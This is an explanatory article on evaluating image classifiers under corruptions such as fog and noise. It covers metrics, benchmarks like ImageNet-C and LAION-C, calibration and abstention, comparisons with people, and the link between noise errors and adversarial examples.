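A has the lower corruption error, but B has the lower relative corruption error. A biologist who needs correct labels should choose A because it is more accurate in both clear weather and fog. The relative score is more useful to a developer who wants to know whether a new training method reduced the effect of fog or just improved the model overall. It should never be reported alone, because a classifier that labels every picture "coyote" loses no accuracy in fog and therefore scores 0.

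Current models show a similar pattern. In *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models*, Sui, Li and colleagues (2025) gave 13 models multiple-choice questions about clean and corrupted pictures. Qwen2.5-VL had the highest accuracy on clean pictures, 66.7%, and the largest drop on corrupted ones, 11.5 points. At 55.2%, it was still the most accurate model on corrupted pictures. Falcon2 dropped 4.0 points, but its accuracy on corrupted pictures was 40.1%.

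### Stability from frame to frame

ImageNet-P, the companion set of short picture sequences, tests whether a classifier keeps giving the same answer while the picture changes slightly. For m sequences of n frames each, the flip probability is

FP = 1/(m(n − 1)) · Σ Σ 1[ f(x_j) ≠ f(x_(j−1)) ]

The bracket equals 1 when the label for frame j differs from the label for the frame before it, and 0 otherwise. The sums run over all sequences and over frames 2 to n. In the noise sequences, each frame has fresh noise, so the test compares it with the clean first frame instead of the previous frame.

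The flip probability formula doesn't use the correct label, so a less accurate classifier can get a better (lower) score. Suppose a sequence has 31 frames of a coyote. One classifier answers "coyote" for the first frame and "bobcat" for the other 30. Its answer changes once in 30 comparisons between consecutive frames, so its flip probability is 3.3%, although it is right on only one frame. Another classifier is right on 30 frames and gets one wrong in the middle of the sequence. Its answer changes twice, so its flip probability is 6.7%.

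Flips were common in the networks of 2019. When the size of the object changed gradually over a sequence, ResNet-18 gave neighbouring frames different labels 15.6% of the time. Hendrycks and Dietterich again divided this by AlexNet's 23.5% to get a flip rate of 66, then averaged the flip rates over ten kinds of change. VGG-19 is more stable than ResNet-18 on this average (66.9 against 72.8), even though VGG-19 has the worse mCE.

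They also reported that adding batch normalization, which rescales signals inside the network, made VGG-19 more robust to corruptions but less stable under small changes. The stability result depends on the measure. The average flip rate improved slightly, from 66.9 to 65.1, while a measure of how much the five most likely labels change places worsened from 78.6 to 80.5. The flip rate is more relevant for a camera that records only the top label.

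### Comparing the answers picture by picture

A loss of accuracy is a net figure. If a corruption turns 50 right answers out of 1,000 into wrong ones, accuracy falls by five points. It falls by the same amount if the corruption spoils 200 right answers and happens to correct 150 wrong ones, but the second model is far less predictable. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Paired Evaluations Reveal Under Visual Perturbations*, separate such cases by matching each picture's clean answer with its answer after corruption. Every pair has one of five outcomes:

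| Outcome | Clean picture | Corrupted picture |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful flip | Right | Wrong |
| Correction | Wrong | Right |
| Persistent error | Wrong | The same wrong label |
| Changed error | Wrong | A different wrong label |
| Retained correctness | Right | Right |

Clean accuracy is the share of harmful flips plus the share of retained correctness. Accuracy under corruption is the share of corrections plus the share of retained correctness. The loss of accuracy is therefore the share of harmful flips minus the share of corrections, and the other three outcomes don't affect it.

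In the experiment by Sui and colleagues, 12.0% of the pairs were harmful flips and 4.8% were corrections. Accuracy fell by 7.2 points, but 16.9% of the answers had changed between right and wrong. These shares are not typical of ordinary questions, because the researchers kept only 849 of their 4,000 questions, favouring those whose answers varied under corruption. They also warn that an answer can stay right while the model's support for it weakens, though in their data the probability of answers that stayed right fell by only about two percentage points on average.

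Even the five counts leave out something that matters to users. Many systems accept an answer only if the model's confidence reaches a threshold, and send the remaining inputs to a person. Wei and colleagues give an example with two pictures of the same class and a threshold of 0.8. The clean answers are both right, with confidences of 0.9 and 0.6. After corruption, one answer is right with a confidence of 0.6 and the other is wrong with a confidence of 0.8. The records can fit together in two ways:

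| | Picture | Clean answer | Answer after corruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | First | Right, 0.9, accepted | Right, 0.6, goes to a person |
| Case 1 | Second | Right, 0.6, goes to a person | Wrong, 0.8, accepted |
| Case 2 | First | Right, 0.9, accepted | Wrong, 0.8, accepted |
| Case 2 | Second | Right, 0.6, goes to a person | Right, 0.6, goes to a person |

Both cases contain one harmful flip, one retained correct answer and one accepted error after corruption. The corruption turns an accepted right answer into an accepted wrong one only in case 2. In case 1, the accepted error comes from a picture that a person would have checked in clear conditions. The first picture in case 1 also creates extra work because the system no longer accepts its right answer.

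Wei and colleagues checked how often this ambiguity occurs across 450 combinations of model and test condition. They kept all the clean records, all the corrupted records and the five counts for each class, but discarded the links between each picture's clean and corrupted records. In 301 combinations, the remaining information did not determine how many accepted right answers had become accepted errors. Testers can avoid the problem by saving one line per picture with the model's answer and confidence for both versions.

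Using the same pictures on both sides of the comparison also makes the measured loss more precise. Under synthetic corruption, the standard error was about 40% smaller than it would have been with two unrelated sets of pictures. Wei and colleagues also used the paired records to choose which pictures to photograph again under real conditions.

### Severity and the choice of levels

Averaging over severities 1 to 5 assumes that the levels represent a sensible range, but the creators of a test choose them. Suppose two invented classifiers have the following accuracies in fog:

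| Severity | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average, 1 to 5 | Average, 1 to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier C | 75% | 70% | 60% | 30% | 10% | 49% | 59% |
| Classifier D | 65% | 60% | 55% | 45% | 35% | 52% | 56% |

D is better over all five levels, but C is better if the tester leaves out level 5, as *SwordBench* does, or uses only level 3. *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (2025), which tests models that label every pixel of a street scene, uses only level 3 because earlier work had found level 1 too weak and level 5 too strong. Each choice is reasonable, but two laboratories that choose differently could recommend different models.

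Real models also change rank in this way. For *CNS-Bench*, Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to make pictures of 100 ImageNet classes with 14 kinds of change, from heavy snow to painting style. They trained a separate adjustment for each class and each kind of change, so they could gradually increase its strength while keeping most of the scene the same. The test has 192,168 pictures at five strengths, and they ran more than 40 classifiers on it.

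In the painting style, a classifier called ViT lost less accuracy than the other designs at low strength and more at high strength. Averaged over all 14 changes, ViT had the worst relative corruption error of the five designs compared, but this average does not show its smaller loss on mildly altered pictures. In the cartoon style, the models ranked in the same order at every strength. Dünkel and colleagues recommend reporting accuracy at each strength instead of a single aggregate.

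Eight of the 14 changes are artistic styles, which cameras in the field do not produce. A generator can also introduce unintended changes. *COD10K-C* (2026) provides evidence from ordinary blur. It tests models that outline camouflaged animals and scores the overlap with the true outline from 0 to 1. The scores of two models, PFNet and ZoomNet, dropped sharply between severities 3 and 4. Averaging over the five levels would make this decline look gradual.

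Dünkel and colleagues also record each picture's failure point, the lowest strength at which the classifier gets it wrong:

s* = min{ s : f(x_s) ≠ y }

Here x_s is the picture at strength s and y is its correct label. The distribution of failure points shows where a model's errors begin. With snow, errors accumulated gradually, while with the cartoon style most appeared around a strength of 1.5. The failure point marks only the first error, and a model may answer correctly again at a higher strength. Sui and colleagues therefore followed each answer through all five severity levels and separated temporary errors from those that lasted through level 5.

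Severity also complicates comparisons between corruptions. In *GRAPE-Bench* (2026), a test for models that answer questions about videos, snow caused the largest average loss among the corruptions applied to driving videos. Each corruption has one fixed setting and its own source videos, so the result doesn't show that snow is harder than the others in general.

### The average and the worst corruption

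An average over corruptions can combine very different results, as with ResNet-50's 18% on ImageNet-C. The table gives three classifiers' accuracy on each corruption, averaged over the five severities, from *uTHCD-C*. The second column is the plain average over all ten corruptions.

| Model | Average | Gaussian noise | Stroke thinning | Impulse noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16-BN | 60.0% | 86.1% | 95.8% | 11.1% |
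| GoogLeNet | 65.5% | 90.0% | 94.0% | 14.5% |
| EfficientNet | 68.6% | 71.5% | 96.5% | 13.4% |

EfficientNet has the best average, but GoogLeNet would work better for someone whose scanner produces Gaussian noise. None of the three models could read characters under impulse noise, which a user would not expect from an average of 60% or more.

Some testers therefore report a model's score on the corruption it handles worst. *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* defines its Generalization Ability Measure as a model's lowest score across all corruptions at a given severity. By an equivalent measure, GoogLeNet ranks first in the table, with 14.5%. Unlike an adversarial test, this measure covers only a fixed list of corruptions.

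The worst score measures a model's largest known weakness, but it depends on a single corruption. In the table, impulse noise produces the worst score for all three models, so a large improvement on blur would not change any of those scores. Adding a corruption to the test can lower the worst score but never raise it. A corruption that makes the pictures unreadable even for people will probably determine the worst score for every model. Testers should name the worst corruption, check that people can still read the pictures, and report the average as well. *GRAPE-Bench* gives two averages, one that counts its 12 corruptions equally and another that counts every question equally.

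Random corruptions can produce different results even at the same setting. *Modality Fault Lines* (2026), a test of models that combine several kinds of input, runs up to three random versions of these corruptions and reports both the mean accuracy and the accuracy on the worst version. If the two differ widely, the score depends on the random draw. But the worst of only three versions is weak evidence about rare failures.

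### Confidence and abstention

Whether a system should accept an answer depends on how well the model's confidence matches its accuracy. Among answers given with 80% confidence, a calibrated model gets 80% right. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, measured how this changes under corruption, using the expected calibration error (ECE). The tester groups answers by confidence and computes

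ECE = Σ (n_b / N) · | accuracy_b − confidence_b |

where n_b is the number of answers in group b and N is the total. Suppose a classifier labels 100 foggy pictures. It gives 80 answers with an average confidence of 0.90 and gets 75% of them right, and it gives the other 20 with a confidence of 0.50 and gets 40% right. The ECE is 0.8 × 0.15 + 0.2 × 0.10, or 0.14.

Ovadia and colleagues tested ResNet-50 on 16 corruptions at five severities. Its calibration worsened as severity increased, and its median expected calibration error (ECE) over the 80 conditions was 0.102. A common remedy, temperature scaling, divides the model's raw scores by one number fitted on clean pictures. It worked well on clean and mildly corrupted pictures but less well as severity rose, and the median ECE was still 0.072. Averaging the predictions of ten separately trained networks lowered the median ECE to 0.032 but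 took ten times as much computation.

*Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) found that the ECE of current-generation models instead fell under stronger distribution shift, even though their accuracy got worse. These models often start out underconfident. If a model is right 90% of the time with 75% confidence, the gap is 15 points. If corruption lowers its accuracy to 78% and its confidence to 72%, the gap shrinks to 6 points, so the ECE improves even though the user gets more wrong answers.

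A low ECE also doesn't mean that confidence helps identify errors. If a model is right 90% of the time and always reports 90% confidence, its ECE is zero, but no threshold can separate its right answers from its wrong ones. AUROC measures this separation directly. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

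In *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, Ferdous (2026) used both measures on two small models that had to choose among four names for the food in a photograph. Qwen2-VL-2B's average stated confidence was between 0.87 and 0.90 in every condition. Under strong glare, it got 87% of answers right, and its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.69. The probabilities it assigned to the words of its answer separated right answers from wrong ones much better, with an AUROC of 0.91.

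In severe low light, accuracy fell from 99% to 22%, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing. Stated confidence fell by only 0.03, and the AUROC of the word probabilities dropped to 0.62. Each condition had only about 100 pictures, so the glare result is based on just 13 errors, though the low-light result is based on 78. Some of the pictures may have been too dark for anyone to read. That would excuse the wrong answers, but the model should still have stated lower confidence. Ferdous recommends checking each picture's brightness before passing it to the model.

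Temperature scaling does little to improve abstention because it changes the confidence values but largely keeps their order. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) found that temperature scaling consistently improved calibration on small, clean photographs but did not bring the model's choice of which answers to reject any closer to the ideal.

A threshold set on clean pictures may also cause a system to reject far more corrupted pictures than intended. *Predicted Class Correction* (2026) studies conformal prediction, which returns a set of plausible labels for each picture. The method uses clean examples to decide how likely a label must be to enter the set. If no label qualifies, the set is empty and the system in effect abstains. This happened for 6.3% of ImageNet-C pictures at brightness severity 3 and 75.7% at contrast severity 5.

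The system abstained on three-quarters of the low-contrast pictures, but its remaining answers were unreliable. Only 5.3% of all these pictures received a set of labels that included the right one, or about 22% of those that received any label. A test of abstention therefore has to report both the share of inputs the system accepts and the error rate among them, separately for each corruption.

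## Whether the model met the corruption in training

A model can score well on ImageNet-C because it recognises objects well enough to handle corruptions that were absent from its training images, or because those images contained the same kinds of corruption. The score alone doesn't distinguish these cases, but only the first gives reason to expect good results on corruptions outside the test.

Hendrycks and Dietterich tried to rule out the second explanation by asking developers not to train on the 15 main corruptions. Developers who train only on ImageNet can comply, because the training set is fixed and they decide which altered pictures to add. Some of ImageNet's photographs are blurred or grainy because they came from the web, but most are clear.

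Many newer models learn from far larger collections than ImageNet. LAION-400M, for example, contains about 400 million captioned pictures that software gathered from the web. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) searched it for the names of ImageNet-C's corruptions and related terms, and easily found pictures with similar damage. To keep such pictures out of training, a developer would have to find and remove every foggy, blurred or heavily compressed picture, and most captions don't mention such things. If a company keeps its training data secret, nobody outside can check. CLIP does much better on ImageNet-C than models trained on ImageNet alone, but Li and colleagues point out that this may only be because its training pictures are more like the test pictures.

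### Training on one noise and testing on another

In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) controlled which distortions their networks saw in training. They trained ResNet-50 networks from scratch to sort pictures into 16 everyday categories, such as dog, car and chair, so random guessing is right 6.25% of the time. Two of the distortions look much alike to a person. Salt-and-pepper noise turns randomly chosen pixels black or white, and uniform noise adds to each pixel a random amount from a fixed range, with every amount equally likely.

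Networks trained on a single distortion beat people on that distortion by a wide margin. But a network trained on salt-and-pepper noise was close to chance on uniform noise, and vice versa.

More variety in training did not solve the problem. Geirhos and colleagues trained two further networks on eight conditions each, leaving out only uniform noise for one and only salt-and-pepper noise for the other. Both did well on their training conditions. On the missing noise they got 11% to 14% right, while a network trained on that noise got more than 70%. The uniform-noise pictures were also grey and low in contrast, but neither property alone is likely to explain the failure, because the network that had not met uniform noise had trained on grey pictures and on low-contrast ones, though not on the combination.

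Without this training, people were more accurate than three standard networks on most of the twelve distortions tested, including several that nobody encounters in daily life. In 82,880 trials, they saw each picture for a fifth of a second and chose one of the 16 categories. The experiment showed that exposure alone can raise a network's score above a person's without making the network robust in general. It used one network design and about a fifth of ImageNet, so it doesn't show how well a much larger model would do on noise it hadn't been trained on.

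Developers rarely train on the test corruptions themselves. They often train on altered copies of the pictures, a method called data augmentation, and these alterations can resemble the test corruptions without breaking the test's rules. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) measured this resemblance in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*. Their measure, the Minimal Sample Distance, is a distance between augmentations and corruptions in a feature space where similar alterations lie close together. Models' performance on corruptions correlated strongly with closeness to their training augmentations. Several recent augmentation methods did significantly worse on new corruptions chosen to look unlike those in ImageNet-C.

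A method can thus fully follow ImageNet-C's rule and still gain much of its advantage from training on similar corruptions. This may also be why ANT's lead over AugMix disappeared on the depth-based corruptions of Kar and colleagues, though they did not measure how closely their corrupted images resembled the training images.

### Six deliberately unnatural distortions

If web data contain every realistic corruption, a test of unfamiliar corruptions has to use unrealistic ones. For their LAION-C test, Li and colleagues designed six distortions, each at five strengths, that they expected to be rare even on the web.

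| Distortion | What the software does | Weakest to strongest setting |
|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | Replaces each tile with part of another photograph of similar average colour | Tiles 4 to 28 pixels wide |
| Glitched | Shifts rectangular regions sideways and separates the colour channels | 4 to 20 regions |
| Vertical Lines | Redraws the picture as short, bent line segments | 224 to 60 columns of segments |
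| Geometric Shapes | Covers the picture with circles, stars and squares | 150 to 1,000 shapes |
| Stickers | Pastes on small squares cut from other photographs | 100 to 1,200 squares |
| Luminance Checkerboard | Brightens and darkens alternate cells of a grid | Changes of 50 to as much as 255 brightness steps |

They grouped 285 ImageNet classes into 16 broad ones, such as bird, boat and fruit, and chose 273 photographs for each broad class. Applying six distortions at five strengths each produced 131,040 pictures. They also removed photographs that showed objects from two classes.

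Li and colleagues give three arguments that LAION-C is less familiar to web-trained models than ImageNet-C. One is the search described above, which quickly turned up counterparts of ImageNet-C's corruptions. Another is that good models' scores bunched together near the top on a version of ImageNet-C with the same 16 classes, but were lower and more spread out on LAION-C. Lower scores are weak evidence of unfamiliarity, because Li and colleagues had set the strongest level of each distortion so that either people or a standard model could only guess. A test can also be hard because it destroys information, and the strongest Stickers setting covers 92% of the object.

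The remaining argument uses the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which measures how much two collections of pictures differ. A network turns every picture into a list of numbers, called features. For each collection, the tester computes the average μ of these lists and their covariance Σ, which describes how the features vary and how they vary together. Then

FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

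where Tr adds up the diagonal of a matrix. With a single feature, this reduces to the squared difference between the averages plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. If the averages are 2 and 5 and the standard deviations 1 and 3, the FID is 9 + 4 = 13. Using features from a CLIP model, Li and colleagues found an FID of about 70 between LAION's pictures and LAION-C, against about 40 between LAION's pictures and ImageNet-C.

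The FID compares whole collections, so it can't detect a small group of similar pictures. If LAION-400M included 100,000 photographic mosaics, they would make up 0.025% of it and hardly change its average, but a model could still learn from them. Li and colleagues based the Glitched effect on a program that anyone can download, so the web probably contains some pictures with a similar effect. Their evidence supports the claim that the distortions are less familiar than ImageNet-C's, but not that models were never trained on anything similar.

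The LAION-C paper also tested how much training on the six distortions raises accuracy. ViT-H, a large web-trained model, was trained further on about 336,000 ImageNet pictures with those distortions. Its average accuracy on LAION-C rose from 57% to 88%, with increases from 51.2% to 93.6% on Vertical Lines and from 24.6% to 67.4% on Stickers. The distorted pictures therefore still contained enough information to identify most of the objects. A developer who trained on LAION-C's distortions and published only the 88% score would appear to have made a large advance in robustness.

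### The best models against the best people

Li and colleagues compared 58 image models and two general-purpose models from 2024, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, with 19 people, who gave 11,400 responses in a darkened cabin. Each person saw a picture for 2.5 seconds and then had two seconds to click on one of 16 icons. The practice pictures had different distortions from the test pictures, so that nobody could learn the test distortions in advance. The table gives accuracy averaged over the five distortion strengths.

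| Distortion | ResNet-50 | EVA-G | GPT-4o | Average person | Best person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 28.0% | 48.8% | 42.8% | 50.8% | 58.0% |
| Vertical Lines | 18.8% | 53.6% | 45.4% | 43.6% | 55.3% |
| Glitched | 20.8% | 70.8% | 65.1% | 71.0% | 78.7% |
| Luminance Checkerboard | 23.4% | 97.2% | 80.1% | 53.1% | 63.4% |
| Geometric Shapes | 21.2% | 81.0% | 54.2% | 34.3% | 40.4% |
| Stickers | 7.0% | 53.4% | 36.5% | 29.1% | 35.7% |
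| All six | 19.9% | 67.5% | 54.1% | 47.0% | 55.2% |

EVA-G, a large image model, had the highest overall score on LAION-C. In 2018, Geirhos and colleagues had found that people did much better than the networks of the time on most distortions. The LAION-C results are good evidence that progress since then hasn't come only from training on the test corruptions, because EVA-G did far better than ResNet-50 on distortions that were probably rare in both models' training data.

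The 55.2% for the best person is the average of the top scores on the six distortions, each the best of about six people. It combines different people's scores because each participant saw only two of the distortions, with 300 pictures of each. This makes it harder for the models to beat than a typical person's score. But EVA-G is itself the best of 58 models, and people might have done better with more time.

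EVA-G's lead comes from the last three distortions, where it averages 77.2%, against 46.5% for the best people. On the first three, it averages 57.7%, between the average person (55.1%) and the best (64.0%). Li and colleagues suggest that masked image modelling, a common training method, may help with Stickers and Geometric Shapes. It hides patches of a picture and trains the model to predict what is missing, which is useful practice for seeing past objects in the way. If this explanation is right, these two distortions are partly familiar to models trained this way. Without these distortions, EVA-G still leads, but by only 67.6% to 63.9%.

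Models and people also made their mistakes on different pictures. Li and colleagues measured this with error consistency:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of pictures on which the person and the model are both right or both wrong, and p_e is the share expected if their errors were unrelated. Suppose a person gets 50% of pictures right and a model 70%. By chance, they would both be right on 35% and both wrong on 15%, so p_e is 0.50. If they match on 65%, κ is (0.65 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50), or 0.3. A value of 1 means they fail on exactly the same pictures. In the experiment, the values for different models stayed below about 0.45.

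One reason may be that models use the background. At the highest strengths of Stickers, the object is almost completely hidden, but some models still named it correctly. Li and colleagues think these models used what they could still see of the background. Visible sea, for example, makes "boat" a better guess than "chair". Relying on the background can cause errors in camera-trap images, because every species appears against the same one.

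### Recognising an object by its outline

A study published in the journal *iScience* in September 2026 seems to contradict the LAION-C results. Südostschweiz's *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen* (2026), a Swiss newspaper report, describes how Mugihiko Kato, Biyu He and colleagues altered 240 pictures from 48 everyday categories. Some became black silhouettes, and others showed only a texture, such as fur. Others were filled with many small copies of objects, which kept the internal details but destroyed the usual overall shape. The researchers compared people with more than 200 networks of many designs. The networks did worse than people whenever recognition depended on the silhouette alone, and no network fully reproduced the human pattern across the conditions.

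Two related experiments indicate how large such a gap between people and networks can be. *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently* used pictures that combined one object's outline with another's texture. Without shading to suggest depth, people identified the shape in 87% of trials and five leading networks in 35%. The tasks differed because only the people knew whether to judge shape or texture, but the networks reached only 61% even when either answer counted as correct. *Contour integration in humans and CNNs* (Herzog, Lonnqvist and colleagues, 2026) tested 50 people and 1,038 networks on broken outlines of objects from 12 categories. According to *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision*, a paper on the same experiment, people still did very well when the outlines were badly broken up, while most networks performed near chance.

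These results are compatible with LAION-C's because the tests remove different information. A silhouette keeps only the outline, while a photograph behind a checkerboard of light and dark cells still has textures, internal parts and a background, and a model can combine them. LAION-C counts an answer as correct however the model arrived at it. Its detailed results also fit the *iScience* finding. The models' advantage over people is largest where intact patches of the photograph survive. It shrinks or disappears where the distortion breaks up local detail throughout the picture, and people beat every model at the strongest setting of Vertical Lines.

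The experiments give less evidence about why networks do badly on outlines. Many researchers believe networks rely too much on texture, but *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) disputes this for convolutional networks (CNNs), the family that includes ResNet-50. It also found that models trained on pictures together with text behaved most like people.

A model's weakness on silhouettes does not show that it will do badly whenever visibility is poor. Voss (2026), in *200 AI Models Share One Surprising Blind Spot*, suggests that the weakness could make a model miss a partly hidden pedestrian or a car in fog. Südostschweiz's account of the study mentions neither partly hidden objects nor fog, and in LAION-C the best models did better than people when shapes or stickers hid most of the object. The finding applies more directly to a deer against a bright dawn sky, where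 the camera records little more than a dark outline. A biologist who expects such pictures should test the model on them separately, even if it does well on fog or noise.

### When familiarity is an advantage

A user might reply that it doesn't matter whether a high score comes from training on the corruption. If a camera will be used in fog, a model trained on fog is what its owner needs, just as a driver who will face snow benefits from having practiced in it.

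A model can train on a named corruption and still be fairly tested on it, as long as the claim is only about that corruption. Suppose the hillside classifier gets 80% right on foggy photographs that were not in its training set. That is a valid measurement of its accuracy in this kind of fog, even if it trained on other foggy photographs. It would be foolish to leave fog out of the training data just to keep the test pure. The measurement also requires that the fog in the test resemble the fog at the site. Whether software-generated fog does so has to be checked against real weather.

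If a model met the test's corruptions in training, its score is not good evidence of how it will handle faults outside the test, such as a cracked lens or a failing sensor. The score also doesn't show why one model does better than another. If a web-trained model beats an ImageNet-trained one on ImageNet-C, the result may justify buying the web-trained model for a foggy site, but it doesn't show that its design generalises better, because the two models also differ in their exposure to corrupted pictures during training. To show that, a developer would have to train both designs on the same pictures, or test them on a corruption that neither has met.

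Most deployments fall between these cases, since they bring mainly familiar corruptions and an occasional strange one. Suppose classifier E gets 80% right on familiar corruptions and 20% on unfamiliar ones, while classifier F gets 70% and 50%. If a share q of the corrupted pictures has an unfamiliar fault, their accuracies are

E: 80 − 60q, F: 70 − 20q

and they are equal when q = 0.25. E is the better choice as long as fewer than a quarter of the corrupted pictures are unfamiliar, and a test limited to familiar corruptions would always favour it. The owner can estimate q only by looking at pictures from the site, and q may rise as the equipment ages.

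Existing models rank more similarly on familiar and unfamiliar tests than this example suggests. Li and colleagues compared the ImageNet-C and LAION-C rankings of 40 models that scored at least 60% on ImageNet-C. Kendall's τ, the share of pairs ranked in the same order minus the share ranked in opposite orders, was 0.66. Leaving ties aside, the two tests therefore ranked about 83% of pairs in the same order. A buyer choosing between two of these models by ImageNet-C score alone would pick the one that does worse on unfamiliar distortions about one time in six.

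Models can also end up being trained on LAION-C. Li and colleagues published the pictures online and asked developers not to train on them except for analysis. ImageNet-C has much the same rule, and LAION-C's will be just as hard to enforce once copies of the pictures spread across the web. Testers can delay the problem by keeping some distortions private, or by inventing new ones after a model's training data have been collected.

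## What random-noise tests say about rare and worst-case errors

A model that gets every picture in a noise test right may still make errors that are too rare to show up in a test of that size. Suppose its true error rate on noisy pictures is p, and a tester gives it n independent noisy pictures. The chance of seeing no errors at all is (1 − p)^n. Setting this chance to 5% gives the largest p that a flawless result leaves open at 95% confidence:

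(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

If a model makes no errors on n independent test pictures, the rule of three puts the 95% upper limit on its error rate at about 3/n. After 10,000 pictures without an error, the rate could still be as high as about 0.03%. A camera that takes 30 frames a second produces 108,000 frames an hour, so that rate would mean about 32 errors an hour. Lowering the limit to one error an hour would take 324,000 independent pictures without an error, and lowering it to one a day would take about 7.8 million.

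Frames from a video are not independent, which weakens the inference further. At 30 frames a second, 10,000 consecutive frames last about five and a half minutes. If the scene changes every ten seconds, they show only about 33 scenes. If the model gets either every frame of a scene right or every frame wrong, the tester has 33 trials, and the limit rises to 3/33, or about 9%. Most video falls between this case and full independence, so a tester should count scenes or recording sessions as well as frames.

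The rule also assumes that the images the model sees in use come from the same distribution as the test images. If the test contained only noise, the rule gives no limit on the error rate in fog. It also gives no limit on the error rate under attack, because an attacker chooses the change to the image instead of drawing it at random.

### From the error rate to the nearest error

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* that errors in random noise nevertheless indicate how small a change an attacker needs to cause an error. They start with a linear classifier, whose decision boundary, the surface where its answer switches from one label to another, is flat.

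Take a picture that this classifier gets right, and let d be its distance from the boundary. Distance here is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the colour values. Gaussian noise adds a random number with standard deviation s to every value, but only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary can carry the picture across. That part is a weighted sum of the random numbers, and the squares of the weights add up to 1. It therefore follows a bell curve with standard deviation s, however many pixels the picture has. The classifier gets a noisy copy wrong when this part is larger than d, so its error rate m is

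m = Φ(−d/s), which gives d = −s · Φ⁻¹(m)

where Φ(t) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below t, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ.

Suppose s is 0.1 and the classifier gets 1% of the noisy copies wrong. Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33, so the nearest error is about 0.23 away. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and a typical noise sample has a length of 0.1 × √150,528, or about 39. The nearest error is almost 170 times closer to the original picture than a typical noisy copy is. Changing 3,500 of the picture's values by one brightness step out of 255 would move it about as far as the nearest error.

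The distance to the nearest error grows slowly as the error rate falls. If a model makes no errors on 10,000 noisy copies, its error rate could still be as high as 0.03%, which would put the nearest error 0.34 away instead of 0.23. Ford and colleagues calculate that even with a noise standard deviation of 0.6, the error rate would have to be below 10⁻¹⁵ for the nearest error to be more than 5 away.

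The m in this formula is the error rate over many noisy copies of one photograph. ImageNet-C has only one copy of each photograph at each noise setting. An error rate of 1% on such a test could mean that every photograph fails 1% of the time or that 1% of the photographs always fail, so the formula can't be applied directly to that rate.

### How well the formula fits trained networks

Neural networks don't have flat boundaries, so Ford and colleagues tested the formula on networks trained on ImageNet and on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. For each test picture, they found the noise strength at which the network got 1% of noisy copies wrong. They then searched for the nearest error with projected gradient descent, an attack that changes the picture in small steps, each chosen to make the network's answer worse.

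Most pictures lay close to the line that the formula predicts. The largest departures came from an adversarially trained network (one trained on pictures altered by an attack), whose errors were farther away than predicted. The measured distances are not exact, because the search stopped at a distance of 1 and may have missed the nearest error.

Results for single pictures can also differ a good deal from the prediction. For a photograph of a panda, the network misclassified 0.1% of noisy copies as a miniature poodle. The predicted distance to the nearest "poodle" error was therefore 0.246, but the attack found one at 0.189. When Ford and colleagues used the attack to search for any wrong label, it found an error at only 0.024.

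If any classifier gets a share m of the noisy copies wrong, and m is below one half, then at least half of the copies lie within −s · Φ⁻¹(m) of an error. Here s is the standard deviation of the Gaussian noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function. For a given m, the median distance to an error is greatest when the boundary between correct and wrong answers is flat. This theorem does not cover the clean picture, so the experiment was needed to test that case.

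A model that is right on 99% of noisy copies but fails under a barely visible attack is therefore behaving much as the formula predicts. The failure doesn't require a strangely shaped boundary. Developers can also use the relation as an easy check on a claimed defence against attacks. Ford and colleagues tested several published ImageNet defences that other researchers had already broken, and none had improved accuracy in Gaussian noise. These defences had only made the errors harder for standard attacks to find.

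Random-noise tests can mislead about worst-case errors. An adversarially trained network for handwritten digits withstood small changes, but its accuracy in Gaussian noise was 78.2%, compared with 96.9% for an ordinary network. It had apparently learned to turn each grey value into black or white, which removes small changes but not large ones.

### Does protection against attacks help with fog?

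The formula is for Gaussian noise, and the results are less clear-cut for other corruptions. Ford and colleagues compared three ways of training the same network on CIFAR-10. The table gives accuracy averaged over five severity levels.

| Training | 15 corruptions | Shot noise | Glass blur | Fog | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.3% | 59.3% | 51.1% | 90.4% | 92.2% |
| Adversarial | 80.9% | 82.8% | 80.2% | 72.7% | 77.0% |
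| With Gaussian noise (up to 0.1) | 81.2% | 91.8% | 79.6% | 71.5% | 58.9% |

Both special training methods raised the network's average score but made it much worse in fog and low contrast. A biologist taking photos in fog would do better with the ordinary network.

In *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?*, Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2019) concluded that they are. They trained ResNet-18 networks on five broad ImageNet classes and scored each one by dividing its accuracy on altered pictures by its accuracy on clean ones. Averaged over ten everyday alterations, the ordinarily trained network scored 0.85, and the adversarially trained ones scored 0.84 or 0.85.

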